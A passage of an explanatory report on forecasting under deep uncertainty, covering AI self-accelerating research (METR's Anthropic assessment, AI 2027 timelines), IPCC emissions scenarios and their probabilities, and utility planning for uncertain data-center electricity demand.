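Eth and Davidson accept that fixed computing would slow progress but think there are ways around it. Better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them each year. Davidson and Houlden add that improvements made after the main training depend less on large experiments. They also report interviews, conducted for the forecast AI 2027, in which researchers expected a tenth of the computing to slow their progress by only 40 percent. The equation behind the table above gives a slowdown of 82 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and 57 percent even at an elasticity of 2. The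 interviews therefore suggest that computing matters less than the table assumes. But they are opinions about a tenfold cut, and with 900 times as much labor, each unit of labor would have a nine-hundredth of the computing.

Economists have since described more places where the loop could weaken. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, lists human labor, training data, and computing for experiments, training and running the AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published a month later, separates two effects of better technology, which gives more AI research per chip and shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The distinction matters for the same reason as in GATE, where unlimited digital workers raised output only fourfold as long as half the tasks needed people. If an AI can't choose good experiments, running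 more copies of it would soon stop helping. However, the October paper's model leaves out the scarcity of computing for experiments, so it can't settle the dispute.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI speeds up research at the developer Anthropic, and its findings became available in November 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on models, computing and staff. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

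Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

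A doubled pace implies a much larger effect on researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Suppose that software and computing each used to contribute half of the progress. If computing keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total:

0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If research depends equally on labor and computing, a threefold speedup requires labor to increase by the square of that, or ninefold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates about tenfold, because faster research has already used up some of the easier discoveries. Anthropic's employees informally estimate 12.

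The same arithmetic magnifies the uncertainty. The ends of the confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, correspond to 4 and 21 times as much labor, and the estimate that includes other developers gives about 3 times as much.

These figures measure how much faster progress has become, not *r*, which determines how the pace changes afterwards. Under Davidson and Houlden's formula, if AI makes software progress eight times as fast and *r* is only 0.7, each doubling takes 9 percent longer than the last. If *r* stayed at that level, it would take 23 doublings, an eight-million-fold improvement, for progress to slow to its pace before AI took over. An observer would therefore see a dramatic acceleration in the first year in either regime.

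The formula also assumes full automation and fixed computing, and neither applied at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computers. He uses an equation in which software progress is proportional to

labor<sup>0.55</sup> × research computing<sup>0.45</sup>

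If both grow by the same factor, computing accounts for 45 percent of the speed-up. Tadepalli puts AI's own share below half once computing is included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but training compute is different from the compute used to test ideas.

A one-time improvement can also speed up progress for a while. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration, mainly in programming and mathematics, that seems to coincide with the first reasoning models in 2024. That acceleration came from a new method and can be explained without an *r* above 1. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to faster progress in late 2025.

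The evidence most relevant to *r* is secret. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. To estimate *r*, outsiders would need separate figures for research labor, computing for experiments and software efficiency over several doublings.

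METR found no strong diminishing returns, which makes an *r* far below 1 less likely. Cotra's argument supports the same conclusion, since a faster pace uses up discoveries faster and AI has to help more each month just to maintain it. If the pace stays doubled for several years while computing and hiring grow at their old rates, that will be evidence about *r*, but one year is too short.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a different threshold, which applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of July 2026 had already crossed an early warning threshold. Both thresholds concern AI's effect on research to date, and a company could cross them whether *r* is above or below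 1.

### A boundary with little room for error

The condition *r* = 1 has the same form as the break-even condition for electricity. Software progress speeds up or slows down depending on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the work needed for the next doubling, just as electricity use rises or falls depending on whether computing grows faster than efficiency. Each condition is a regime map in its simplest form and doesn't include a date. The elasticity of substitution adds a second axis, because *r* can't stay above 1 for long if computing is a strict complement.

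But an error has very different consequences in the two maps. In the KAIST study's demand equation, an error in the income elasticity changes the growth rate of demand for computing by a fixed amount. If income grows 2 percent a year, raising the elasticity by a fifth, from 2.5 to 3.0, makes demand 3 percent higher after three years and 22 percent higher after 20. An error in *r* changes how quickly growth speeds up or slows down, so its effects compound much faster. The next table shows how much software improves in three years if the first doubling takes four months and there is no ceiling.

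| *r* | Improvement if *p* = 1 | Improvement if *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 53 times | 190 times |
| 0.9 | 130 times | 310 times |
| 1.0 | 512 times | 512 times |
| 1.1 | 6,500 times | 870 times |
| 1.2 | 29 billion times | 1,500 times |

Raising *r* by 20 percent, from 1.0 to 1.2, multiplies the result by about 3 in the right-hand column and by more than 50 million in the middle one. The middle column is an extreme case, and a ceiling would end the growth long before software became billions of times better. But even with *p* = 0.3, a 20 percent error in *r* adds about 195 percent to the result after three years, more than 60 times as much as the same percentage error in the income elasticity.

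Davidson and Houlden call *p* the less important parameter, and it doesn't affect which regime applies. But it largely determines how much an error in *r* matters over the first few years, so a forecaster who wants numbers needs to know both *p* and *r*.

Modelers can often accept a rough value for an elasticity and report a range. But the published range for *r*, from 0.4 to 3.6, spans both regimes and every row of this table. A point forecast based on *r* = 1.2 would hide this uncertainty, while a regime map at least shows it and which measurements would reduce it.

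### What each regime means for electricity

A software feedback loop on fixed hardware needs hardly any extra power, because the same chips run better programs. If *r* is well above 1 and compute isn't a bottleneck, AI could become far more capable within a year while its electricity use barely changes, and capability would then no longer be a useful guide to power demand.

Electricity use could still rise later, since better software makes each chip more valuable. In GATE, the price of effective compute is 1 / (H × S), where H is the computation that a dollar of hardware can perform in a year and S is software efficiency. Suppose that software becomes 1,000 times as efficient, the price falls by the same factor, and chips and incomes don't change. The effect on electricity depends on the price elasticity of demand:

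| Price elasticity | Demand for effective compute | Physical computing and electricity |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 126 times | 0.13 times |
| −1.0 | 1,000 times | 1 times |
| −1.2 | 3,980 times | 4 times |

The boundary is at −1. The first and last values are the central and high cases that Kim and colleagues tested, so their range includes both a steep fall and a fourfold rise. A fall is unlikely in the near term, because demand for AI already exceeds what the available chips can serve, and companies would use any freed capacity for other customers. A rapid rise is also hard, because new grid connections take years and software could go through many doublings before the first new power station opened.

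If computing is a bottleneck for research, AI progress and electricity use stay linked. Each improvement in AI researchers makes the chips on which they test ideas more valuable, which gives companies a reason to build more data centers even if software is improving quickly. Tadepalli concludes that limiting research computing would then be an effective way to regulate AI. A power shortage would have a similar, unintended effect.

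If *r* is below 1, software progress slows unless companies keep adding compute or researchers. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the effective compute used to develop AI has grown about tenfold a year, with software and hardware each contributing a factor of about 3.2. With chips becoming 1.4 times as efficient each year, the hardware growth requires 2.3 times as much power annually. If software stopped improving and companies tried to maintain the tenfold pace with chips alone, they would need about seven times as much power every year. Starting from 30 GW, they would need almost 1,500 GW after two years, more than 40 percent of the world's average electricity generation. Companies couldn't build that much, so AI progress would slow while AI's electricity use kept rising.

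## Emissions scenarios issued without probabilities

A regime map shows which growth rates of computing, or which values of *r*, lead to which outcome, but not how likely those values are. Climate researchers have argued since 2000 about whether leaving out probabilities is a defect. That year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a set of emissions scenarios and deliberately gave them no probabilities. Researchers have used such sets ever since, so there is a long record of what people do with them.

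### Forty scenarios and no best guess

The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES) contains 40 scenarios up to 2100, produced with six computer models. The IPCC assigned no probability to any of them and warned that statistics about the set "do not represent the likelihood of their occurrence". The writing team also agreed that there was no "business-as-usual" scenario. They based the set on four storylines partly because an even number has no middle one that readers could mistake for the most likely.

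Using these scenarios, the IPCC reported that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C over the coming century. The top of the range had previously been 3.5 °C, and policymakers could not tell from the new report how likely 5.8 °C was. The IPCC (2007) later noted that some combinations of factors that lead to high emissions, such as fast growth in both population and income per person, appear less likely than others.

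The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that people can't use scenarios without some idea of their likelihood. If experts don't provide one, users will pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. Decision-makers will also estimate the likelihoods themselves, without the techniques experts have for controlling known biases in judgment.

Other researchers did assign probabilities that year. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper estimated warming of 1.7 to 4.9 °C, while John Reilly and colleagues put the 90 percent limits at 1.1 and 4.5 °C. Both ranges exclude 5.8 °C. But Wigley and Raper treated 35 SRES scenarios as equally likely, which the IPCC (2007) called the most controversial assumption in their study.

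Even with equal weights, the probability of a group of scenarios depends on what the analyst counts. Of the 40 SRES scenarios, 17 belong to a family called A1, in which the economy grows fast and population peaks around mid-century. A1 has a probability of 43 percent if every scenario has the same weight, but 25 percent if each of the four families does. The difference comes only from how many variants of A1 the modelers chose to run.

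### Do social futures have probabilities?

Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who both helped write the SRES, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes, "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". They argued that social futures have no meaningful frequencies. A meteorologist can count how often it rained after similar weather, but there is only one 21st century, so there is no comparable record of how often a world like ours stopped burning coal.

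This argument is not decisive, because a probability can also express a degree of belief. An insurer can price coverage for a new rocket's first flight with no record of earlier flights. According to the IPCC's *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities are not Always Explicitly Distinguished*, even the endless series of identical trials behind an "objective" probability is only a device that helps scientists quantify uncertainty.

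The practical objections are stronger. The IPCC report's lead authors agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was accepted and documented well enough to pass review. People also react to forecasts. If governments believe high emissions are likely, for example, they may adopt policies that make them unlikely. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider such reactions largely impossible to predict.

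In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues add that officials tend to believe whichever probabilities suit their values, and to treat any published distribution as a fact about the world. Another reason for caution is that energy modelers at the time generally underestimated how fast solar power would become cheap and spread. Probabilities based on their models would probably have given too much weight to futures that run on coal, and the IPCC would have lent those probabilities its authority.

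### How an upper case became "business as usual"

The next set of standard scenarios, the four Representative Concentration Pathways, also had no probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, is named after the 8.5 watts per square meter of extra heat that greenhouse gases trap in 2100. Its developers placed it at about the 90th percentile of the published scenarios without climate policy, but many studies of floods, harvests and economic damage called it "business as usual". The mistake is understandable, because RCP8.5 assumes no climate policy and its name doesn't show that it is extreme in other ways.

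Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this practice in *Nature* in 2020. They pointed out that emissions as high as RCP8.5's generally require coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which would exceed some estimates of recoverable reserves. RCP8.5 leads to almost 5 °C of warming, whereas they expected about 3 °C under the policies of the time. They wanted researchers to label the pathway an unlikely worst case and to run more plausible scenarios alongside it.

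Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year on the grounds that its total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of the actual total. Hausfather and Peters replied that this match relied on emissions from land use, which are very uncertain. Even a reliable match over 15 years would be weak evidence about coal use in 2090.

A better defense of RCP8.5 is that it helps researchers study the effects of strong warming, however likely or unlikely the pathway is. Strong warming stands out from natural swings in the weather, so climate modelers can use it to study how ice sheets or rainfall respond. If warming soils and thawing permafrost release more carbon than expected, lower human emissions could also lead to very high concentrations. But an economist who uses RCP8.5 to estimate the expected cost of inaction will get too high a figure. Because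 the same files served both purposes and came without a stated likelihood, many users did not notice the difference.

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, research groups run the same scenarios through different climate models. The highest emissions scenario for the project's next phase, the seventh (CMIP7), is lower than before. According to MatthewDahlhausen's (2026) summary, *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*, the team dropped the 8.5 pathway largely because of climate policy and cheap technology, since renewables and batteries now cost so little that heavy use of coal for electricity is no longer plausible. The IAM Consortium's *Scenarios for CMIP7* explains that the world could still warm by more than 4 °C by 2100 in the new high scenario, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected.

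The new set has no "business as usual" baseline. It labels scenarios by whether climate policy is weaker than today's, about the same, or stronger. The medium scenario, which assumes current policy, leads to about 2.9 °C of warming. These labels are not probabilities, but an economist can use them to choose a starting scenario. They will need updating as policies change, just as RCP8.5 became less plausible when solar power became cheap.

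### Why counting scenarios doesn't give a probability

IPCC reports also summarize hundreds of scenarios from many research groups, for example by giving the median year in which emissions reach net zero. These scenarios are the ones that researchers happened to submit, not a random sample of possible futures, so the median is not an estimate of the most likely date, though readers can easily mistake it for one. A group that submits 13 versions of a scenario has 13 times the influence of a group that submits one. One group did submit 13 almost identical scenarios for the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, and the report left them out of its emission statistics.

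Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, replace such case-by-case decisions with a formula for the weight of each scenario:

weight = R × Q / D

R is the scenario's relevance to the question, between 0 and 1. Q is its quality, also between 0 and 1, measured for example by how well its early years match observed emissions. D is 1 for a unique scenario and larger for one that resembles others in emissions, the economy, energy use, and methods of cutting emissions.

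Suppose a database holds ten equally good and relevant scenarios. Eight are near copies from one group and show rising emissions, while the other two are unique and show falling emissions. By a simple count, 80 percent of the scenarios show rising emissions. If each copy instead gets a weight of 1/8 and each unique scenario a weight of 1, the copies have a total weight of 1 and the other two have a total weight of 2, so the weighted share with rising emissions is 33 percent.

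In the IPCC's latest database, correcting for similarity among scenarios mostly has small effects. For the 97 scenarios that keep warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, it hardly changes the median year in which carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero. But the median for all greenhouse gases together moves from 2098 to 2088, probably because only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net zero for all gases before 2100. The median scenario is the 49th, so it is among the last few to get there, where a small change in the weights can move the median by years. Among those 50 scenarios alone, the median moves only from 2071 to 2068.

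These weights are not probabilities either. A high D means a scenario adds little new information, but five groups may submit similar scenarios because the future they describe is plausible. Beath and colleagues warn that correcting for similarity can favor barely realistic scenarios, and that reweighting cannot reveal futures nobody has modeled. They also warn that interested parties may choose weights that support a preferred story, so they want users to report and justify every choice.

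*Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations* compares the standard scenarios with model runs whose inputs have probability distributions, which gives each scenario a relative likelihood. These likelihoods would help a city with a limited budget decide how high to build its sea wall. But they depend on the distributions someone chose for the inputs, so Schneider's opponents could raise the same objections to them.

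### AI forecasters do publish probabilities

Forecasts of AI capability have mostly followed Schneider's advice. A prominent example comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), described month by month how AI might surpass human researchers during 2027. Many readers took the year in the title as the forecast. The group later added a note that 2027 had been only the single most likely year, and that its members' median estimates were somewhat later.

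The most likely year can come before the median when the later possibilities are spread over many years. For example, if the chance of arrival were 25 percent for 2027, 20 percent for 2028, 15 percent for 2029 and 40 percent for all later years, 2027 could be the most likely year, but the cumulative chance wouldn't pass 50 percent until 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. On that reading, people mistook an upper case for a central one, as they did with RCP8.5, but the AI 2027 authors had probabilities they could use to correct the mistake.

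Those probabilities have changed often. Except in the last row, the table follows the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author. The milestones differ, so the table shows the direction of each revision better than its size.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI progress accelerates sharply by automating research | Median 2028, previously 2027 |
| April 2026 | AI companies would rather lose all their human programmers than their AI programmers | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
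| August 2026 | AI companies would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | 50 percent chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Same as in August | Likely in 2027, according to all the authors |

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecast little in August, and wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better methods and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the group's most aggressive, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 percent.

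The new forecast gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecast for AI researchers assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so its probabilities apply only within that scenario. This assumption sets aside the problem that people react to forecasts, though the group published its forecast partly to bring about such a slowdown.

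### What the numbers add, and what their instability shows

A probability lets a decision-maker weigh the cost of a precaution against the loss it would prevent. Suppose a government could avoid a loss of $100 billion by preparing for such AI before 2028. If the preparations cost $10 billion, they are worthwhile when the chance is above 10 percent, so both ends of the 35 to 65 percent range support them. If they cost $50 billion, the threshold is 50 percent, and the decision depends on where in the range the probability falls. A map could show the government what would have to happen for the AI to arrive, but not whether the preparations are worth paying for at either price.

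Forecasters can also check predictions that had specific dates against what happened. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In November, the group estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two findings are about different things, but a reader who had seen only the February one would have been badly prepared for the November one.

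Revising a forecast after important news is not a fault. An event with a 4 percent chance should happen one time in 25, and a forecaster who never saw one would be giving probabilities that were too cautious. But such a surprise is evidence against the model. Suppose that the group had been 90 percent sure of its August model, and that some rival model gave a 40 percent chance of the same speed-up. Confidence in the August model should then fall to

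(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.40) ≈ 47 percent.

This calculation treats the speed-up as certain, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. A lower true value would count less against the August model.

Lifland and colleagues did not yet know what had gone wrong, so they kept the old model and discarded every run that did not match METR's finding. In the remaining runs, the median date for AI that can replace the best human researchers is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering is a good way to use new evidence if the equations are right, but the surviving runs come from the outer few percent of the old distribution, and some may match November's data for the wrong reasons. When the group also required the runs to match an estimate for May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

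Experts who read the same METR report also disagreed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions ranging from AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that AI could take over within a year to skepticism from many others. This is deep uncertainty as Lempert and colleagues define it, and averaging the answers would hide the disagreement.

The regime boundary for self-accelerating software progress, by contrast, is still at *r* = 1. METR's report changed people's views about which side of it AI development is on. An error in the group's equations could put the boundary in the wrong place. But most news changes the probabilities of the inputs long before it changes the equations, so a map of regimes usually stays valid longer than a forecast based on it.

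### Mapping first and adding probabilities afterwards

The two sides of the climate dispute were closer than they seemed, and several researchers sought a compromise. O'Neill's *Conditional Probabilistic Population Projections* gave population growth a probability distribution within a given storyline, without deciding how likely the storyline was. Dessai and Hulme also saw considerable scope for combining conditional probabilities with scenarios.

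Lempert and colleagues recommend starting from the available policies. The analyst runs each policy through many scenarios and looks for the conditions in which it performs badly, much as in scenario discovery. The analyst then asks how likely those conditions would have to be for a different policy to be better. In an earlier study of near-term emission cuts, the best choice depended almost entirely on two of the uncertainties examined, the probability of severe climate damage and the probability of large swings in the climate, so experts would have to discuss two numbers instead of dozens.

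AI's electricity use is a convenient example because its map is simple. Electricity use rises when computing grows faster than efficiency. Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a factory for electrical transformers that will be profitable only if AI's electricity use is rising in 2032. It asks two forecasters, Ana and Ben, how fast computing will be growing that year. They agree on the probabilities for efficiency growth, shown in the column headings. All the probabilities are invented.

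| Computing grows by a factor of | Ana's probability | Ben's probability | Efficiency improves 1.2 times (30%) | 1.35 times (50%) | 1.5 times (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% | 40% | falls | falls | falls |
| 1.3 | 20% | 30% | rises | falls | falls |
| 1.6 | 40% | 20% | rises | rises | rises |
| 2.2 | 30% | 10% | rises | rises | rises |

The last three columns are the map, and both forecasters accept them. If computing growth and efficiency are independent, the chance that electricity use is rising is the probability of the bottom two rows plus 30 percent of the probability of the row for 1.3:

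Ana: 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 76 percent

Ben: 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 39 percent

Whether this disagreement matters depends on the decision. If the factory would earn $400 million when electricity use is rising and lose $100 million when it is falling, the company breaks even when the probability of rising use is 100 / (100 + 400) = 20 percent. Ana and Ben both put the probability above that, so the company can build without finding out who is right. If the gain and the loss are both $300 million, the break-even probability is 50 percent, and the two forecasts lead to opposite decisions.

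In that case, more research on chip efficiency would probably not settle the matter, because efficiency affects the outcome only in the row for 1.3. Whatever the forecasters assume about efficiency, including any link between it and computing growth, Ana's answer stays between 70 and 90 percent and Ben's between 30 and 60 percent. The company should ask how likely computing is to grow by a factor of 1.6 or more. If the two slower rates are equally likely and the efficiency chances stay as in the table, the factory breaks even when that probability is 41 percent. Ana puts it at 70 percent and Ben at 30 percent, so their disagreement is now about one number, and the company knows which evidence would change its decision.

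Someone still has to use judgment to choose the rows, and the table's probabilities don't cover changes that the map leaves out, such as a government limit on new data centers. But asking for the map alone would not let the company avoid judgment. A manager who received the table without Ana's and Ben's columns might well treat the four rows as equally likely, though neither forecaster believes they are. That would give a 58 percent chance of rising electricity use and lead the company to build.

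## Planning power supply for uncertain data center demand

An electric utility has to decide which power plants to build based on its forecast of data center demand. A large gas plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, and then runs for decades. A utility that wants a new plant in 2029 therefore has to commit to building it before knowing how many data centers will open.

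Georgia Power made such a commitment in December 2025. The state's regulator, the Georgia Public Service Commission, allowed it to add 9.885 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, mostly for data centers and other large customers. Its peak demand in 2024 was 16.6 GW.

### Requests for 73 gigawatts

Georgia Power's 2022 plan included no significant growth from data centers. Forecasts changed sharply within a year, and the company now reports every quarter on its "pipeline", the projects that may need electricity by the mid-2030s. Kadoa's *US Datacenter Tracker* compiles these reports. The table gives the tracker's figures for large projects, in GW. Customers count as committed once they have signed a contract or a formal request for service.

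| Quarter | Pipeline | Committed | Construction started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 19.6 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Q1 2025 | 52.1 | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| Q2 2025 | 56.8 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Q3 2025 | 50.9 | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| Q4 2025 | 65.9 | 11.8 | 8.0 |
| Q1 2026 | 73.1 | 12.4 | 8.5 |

Utility Dive reported that the pipeline shrank by 6 GW in the third quarter of 2025 because projects totaling 14.3 GW left it. In the next quarter it grew by 15 GW, almost as much as Georgia Power's peak demand. Commitments rose throughout, including by 25 percent in the quarter when the pipeline shrank. Anyone watching only the pipeline that quarter would have concluded that demand was weakening.

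### Why requests overstate demand

Some requests are duplicates, because developers often apply to several utilities for the same data center and withdraw the applications that turn out to be slow or expensive, a practice known as queue shopping. Other requests are speculative, because an application commits the developer to very little. The energy research nonprofit RMI found that over 80 percent of Georgia Power's pipeline was still at an early stage, without binding contracts or financial commitments (*Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*).

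Ohio regulators approved a rule that data centers must pay for 85 percent of the electricity they request for 12 years, whether or not they use it. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) reports that requests to the utility AEP Ohio then fell from 30 to 13 GW. Some of the missing 17 GW may have been real projects that developers took to states with easier terms.

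Even data centers that open tend to use less power than they asked for. The Texas grid operator ERCOT found that large projects due between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average, and that data centers reached only about half their requested load. ERCOT now builds both findings into its forecasts.

Georgia Power also discounts its pipeline. It runs thousands of random simulations in which each project has some chance of going to another location or utility, opening late, or staying small. The simulations produce a probability distribution, but the company plans for the median, so the regulator gets a point forecast. In the forecast behind the 2025 decision, summer peak demand grows by 9.7 GW between 2025 and 2031, less than a fifth of the pipeline at the time.

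The Commission's own staff thought that even this was too much. Trokey, Drugan and Pol (2025), in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, told the Commission that data centers were using less power than the simulations had predicted and that developers were canceling projects. When one commissioner accused the staff's witnesses of not wanting growth, Pol answered that they also expected plenty of it and that the disagreement was about "degrees of materialization" (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). Both sides therefore expected the same regime but disagreed about how much growth it would bring.

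### Who pays if the data centers don't come

A regulated utility recovers the cost of its power plants through customers' bills, over as long as 45 years for a gas plant. If the expected data centers never open, the remaining customers have to cover the cost. Newsome, Hayet and Wellborn (2025), a second group of staff witnesses, estimated in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits* that Georgia Power's request would add $3.4 billion a year to its costs, or about $20 a month for a typical household. That estimate spreads the cost over all the electricity the company expects to sell in 2031, including to data centers. If a third of that total went unsold, the same calculation would give about $31 a month.

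Contracts gave only partial protection. Georgia's rules allow minimum bills and termination penalties for large customers, but contracts under those rules supported only about 1.9 GW of the request. Most of the other contracts dated from 2023 and 2024 and let customers leave without penalty. Trokey and colleagues also warned that once the Commission has certified a plant, it can't stop the utility from recovering the certified cost merely because the plant turns out to be unnecessary.

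The best-known example of such a failure is the Washington Public Power Supply System, a public power agency in the Pacific Northwest. Electricity demand there had grown 7 percent a year for 20 years, doubling every decade. Forecasters assumed that the trend would continue, and the agency began building five nuclear reactors. Then the energy shocks of the 1970s ended the trend. The agency completed only one of the reactors, and in July 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds. Some customers in the region are still paying for the unfinished reactors.

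Building too little also causes harm, so planners can't avoid risk simply by choosing a low forecast. In August 2020, demand in California exceeded planning targets during a heat wave, and grid operators ordered blackouts that affected nearly half a million people. A utility short of capacity can also make new customers wait years for a connection.

### One forecast or several decision points

Deterministic planning starts from a single demand forecast *D* and finds the cheapest set of power plants *x* that can meet it:

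choose *x* to minimize cost(*x*, *D*).

A planner can repeat this for other forecasts, but the result is a separate plan for each future, with no advice on which one to start building. Adaptive planning divides the decision in two. The planner chooses *x* now, learns more about demand, and then chooses the remaining plants:

choose *x* to minimize cost(*x*) + Σ p(*D*) × (lowest cost of completing the system if demand is *D*).

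Here p(*D*) is the probability of demand level *D*. The first step must be the same in every future because the planner doesn't yet know which one will occur, but later steps can differ.

EPRI's *Quantifying the Impact of Large Load Uncertainty* compares the two approaches using a model that chooses which power plants to build over several decades. Its stylized scenarios vary the amount, timing, location, and flexibility of new demand. The adaptive plans had lower expected costs and better reliability.

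The lower expected cost results partly from the method. An adaptive planner can always choose the same first step as a deterministic one, so if both face the same scenarios with the same probabilities, the adaptive plan can't cost more on average. The differences in what gets built are more informative. According to EPRI's *Long-Term Electric System Planning Under Load Uncertainty*, adaptive plans tend to use a more diverse mix of resources, invest earlier in solar power and short-duration batteries, and retire firm plants (those that can run whenever needed) more slowly.

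These choices make it easier for a utility to change its plans later. A utility can install batteries quickly and in small steps. In Georgia Power's request, most of the new batteries were due by November 2028, a year before the first new gas plants. Keeping an old plant open for a few more years avoids a 45-year commitment, although it increases emissions if the plant burns coal. Georgia's regulators had already postponed some retirements, which preserved about 0.9 GW until 2034.

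RMI's *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand* modeled a mid-sized Midwestern utility that prepares for many data centers when only some of them arrive. Overbuilding cost the average household $118 a year more than a correct forecast would have if the utility relied mainly on gas plants, and $94 more if it chose the cheapest mix of resources. The cheapest mixes for high and low demand both included at least 4.3 GW of solar power, 0.3 GW of batteries and 0.7 GW of gas by 2030, so the utility could start on those without knowing how much demand would materialize.

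RMI did not estimate the cost of building too little capacity because its model could not represent that cost well. Its results therefore support a better mix of plants, but a regulator can't use them to decide how much capacity to approve.

### A regret table for two plans

To decide how much to approve, a planner has to compare the two kinds of mistake. Suppose a utility can commit to 10 GW of new plants now, or commit to 3 GW now and decide on the rest in two years. If demand is high, waiting costs more than committing to everything now, because some plants come online late and at higher prices. Regret is again how much more a choice costs than the best choice for the future that occurs. The costs below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

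| Plan | Cost if demand is high | Cost if demand is low | Regret if high | Regret if low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 40 | 32 | 0 | 7 |
| Build in stages | 43 | 25 | 3 | 0 |

A planner who does not use probabilities and wants to limit the worst regret would build in stages, because the worst regret is 7 for building everything now and 3 for building in stages. If high demand has probability *p*, the expected regret is 7 × (1 − *p*) for building everything now and 3 × *p* for building in stages.

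| Probability of high demand | Expected regret, everything now | Expected regret, in stages | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.9 | 0.9 | In stages |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1.5 | In stages |
| 70% | 2.1 | 2.1 | Equal |
| 90% | 0.7 | 2.7 | Everything now |

The preferred plan flips at 70 percent. In general, the flip occurs at

*p* = regret from overbuilding / (regret from overbuilding + regret from waiting).

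If a shortage of gas turbines raised the regret from waiting from 3 to 10, the probability at which the preferred plan changes would move to 7/17, or 41 percent. Two people who agree about future demand can therefore prefer different plans if they disagree about the regret from waiting.

A financial guarantee also moves the flip for those it protects. If the utility's shareholders agreed to absorb $4 billion of the $7 billion loss from overbuilding, and households bore all the other losses, the flip for households would fall to 3/6, or 50 percent. The flip for society as a whole would stay at 70 percent, because the guarantee shifts part of the loss without reducing the total.

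### Signposts

Building in stages helps only if the planner learns something before the second decision. A signpost is an observation that shows which regime is developing, early enough to change the plan. It is useful only if planners have set a threshold and agreed on what to do when the observation crosses it.

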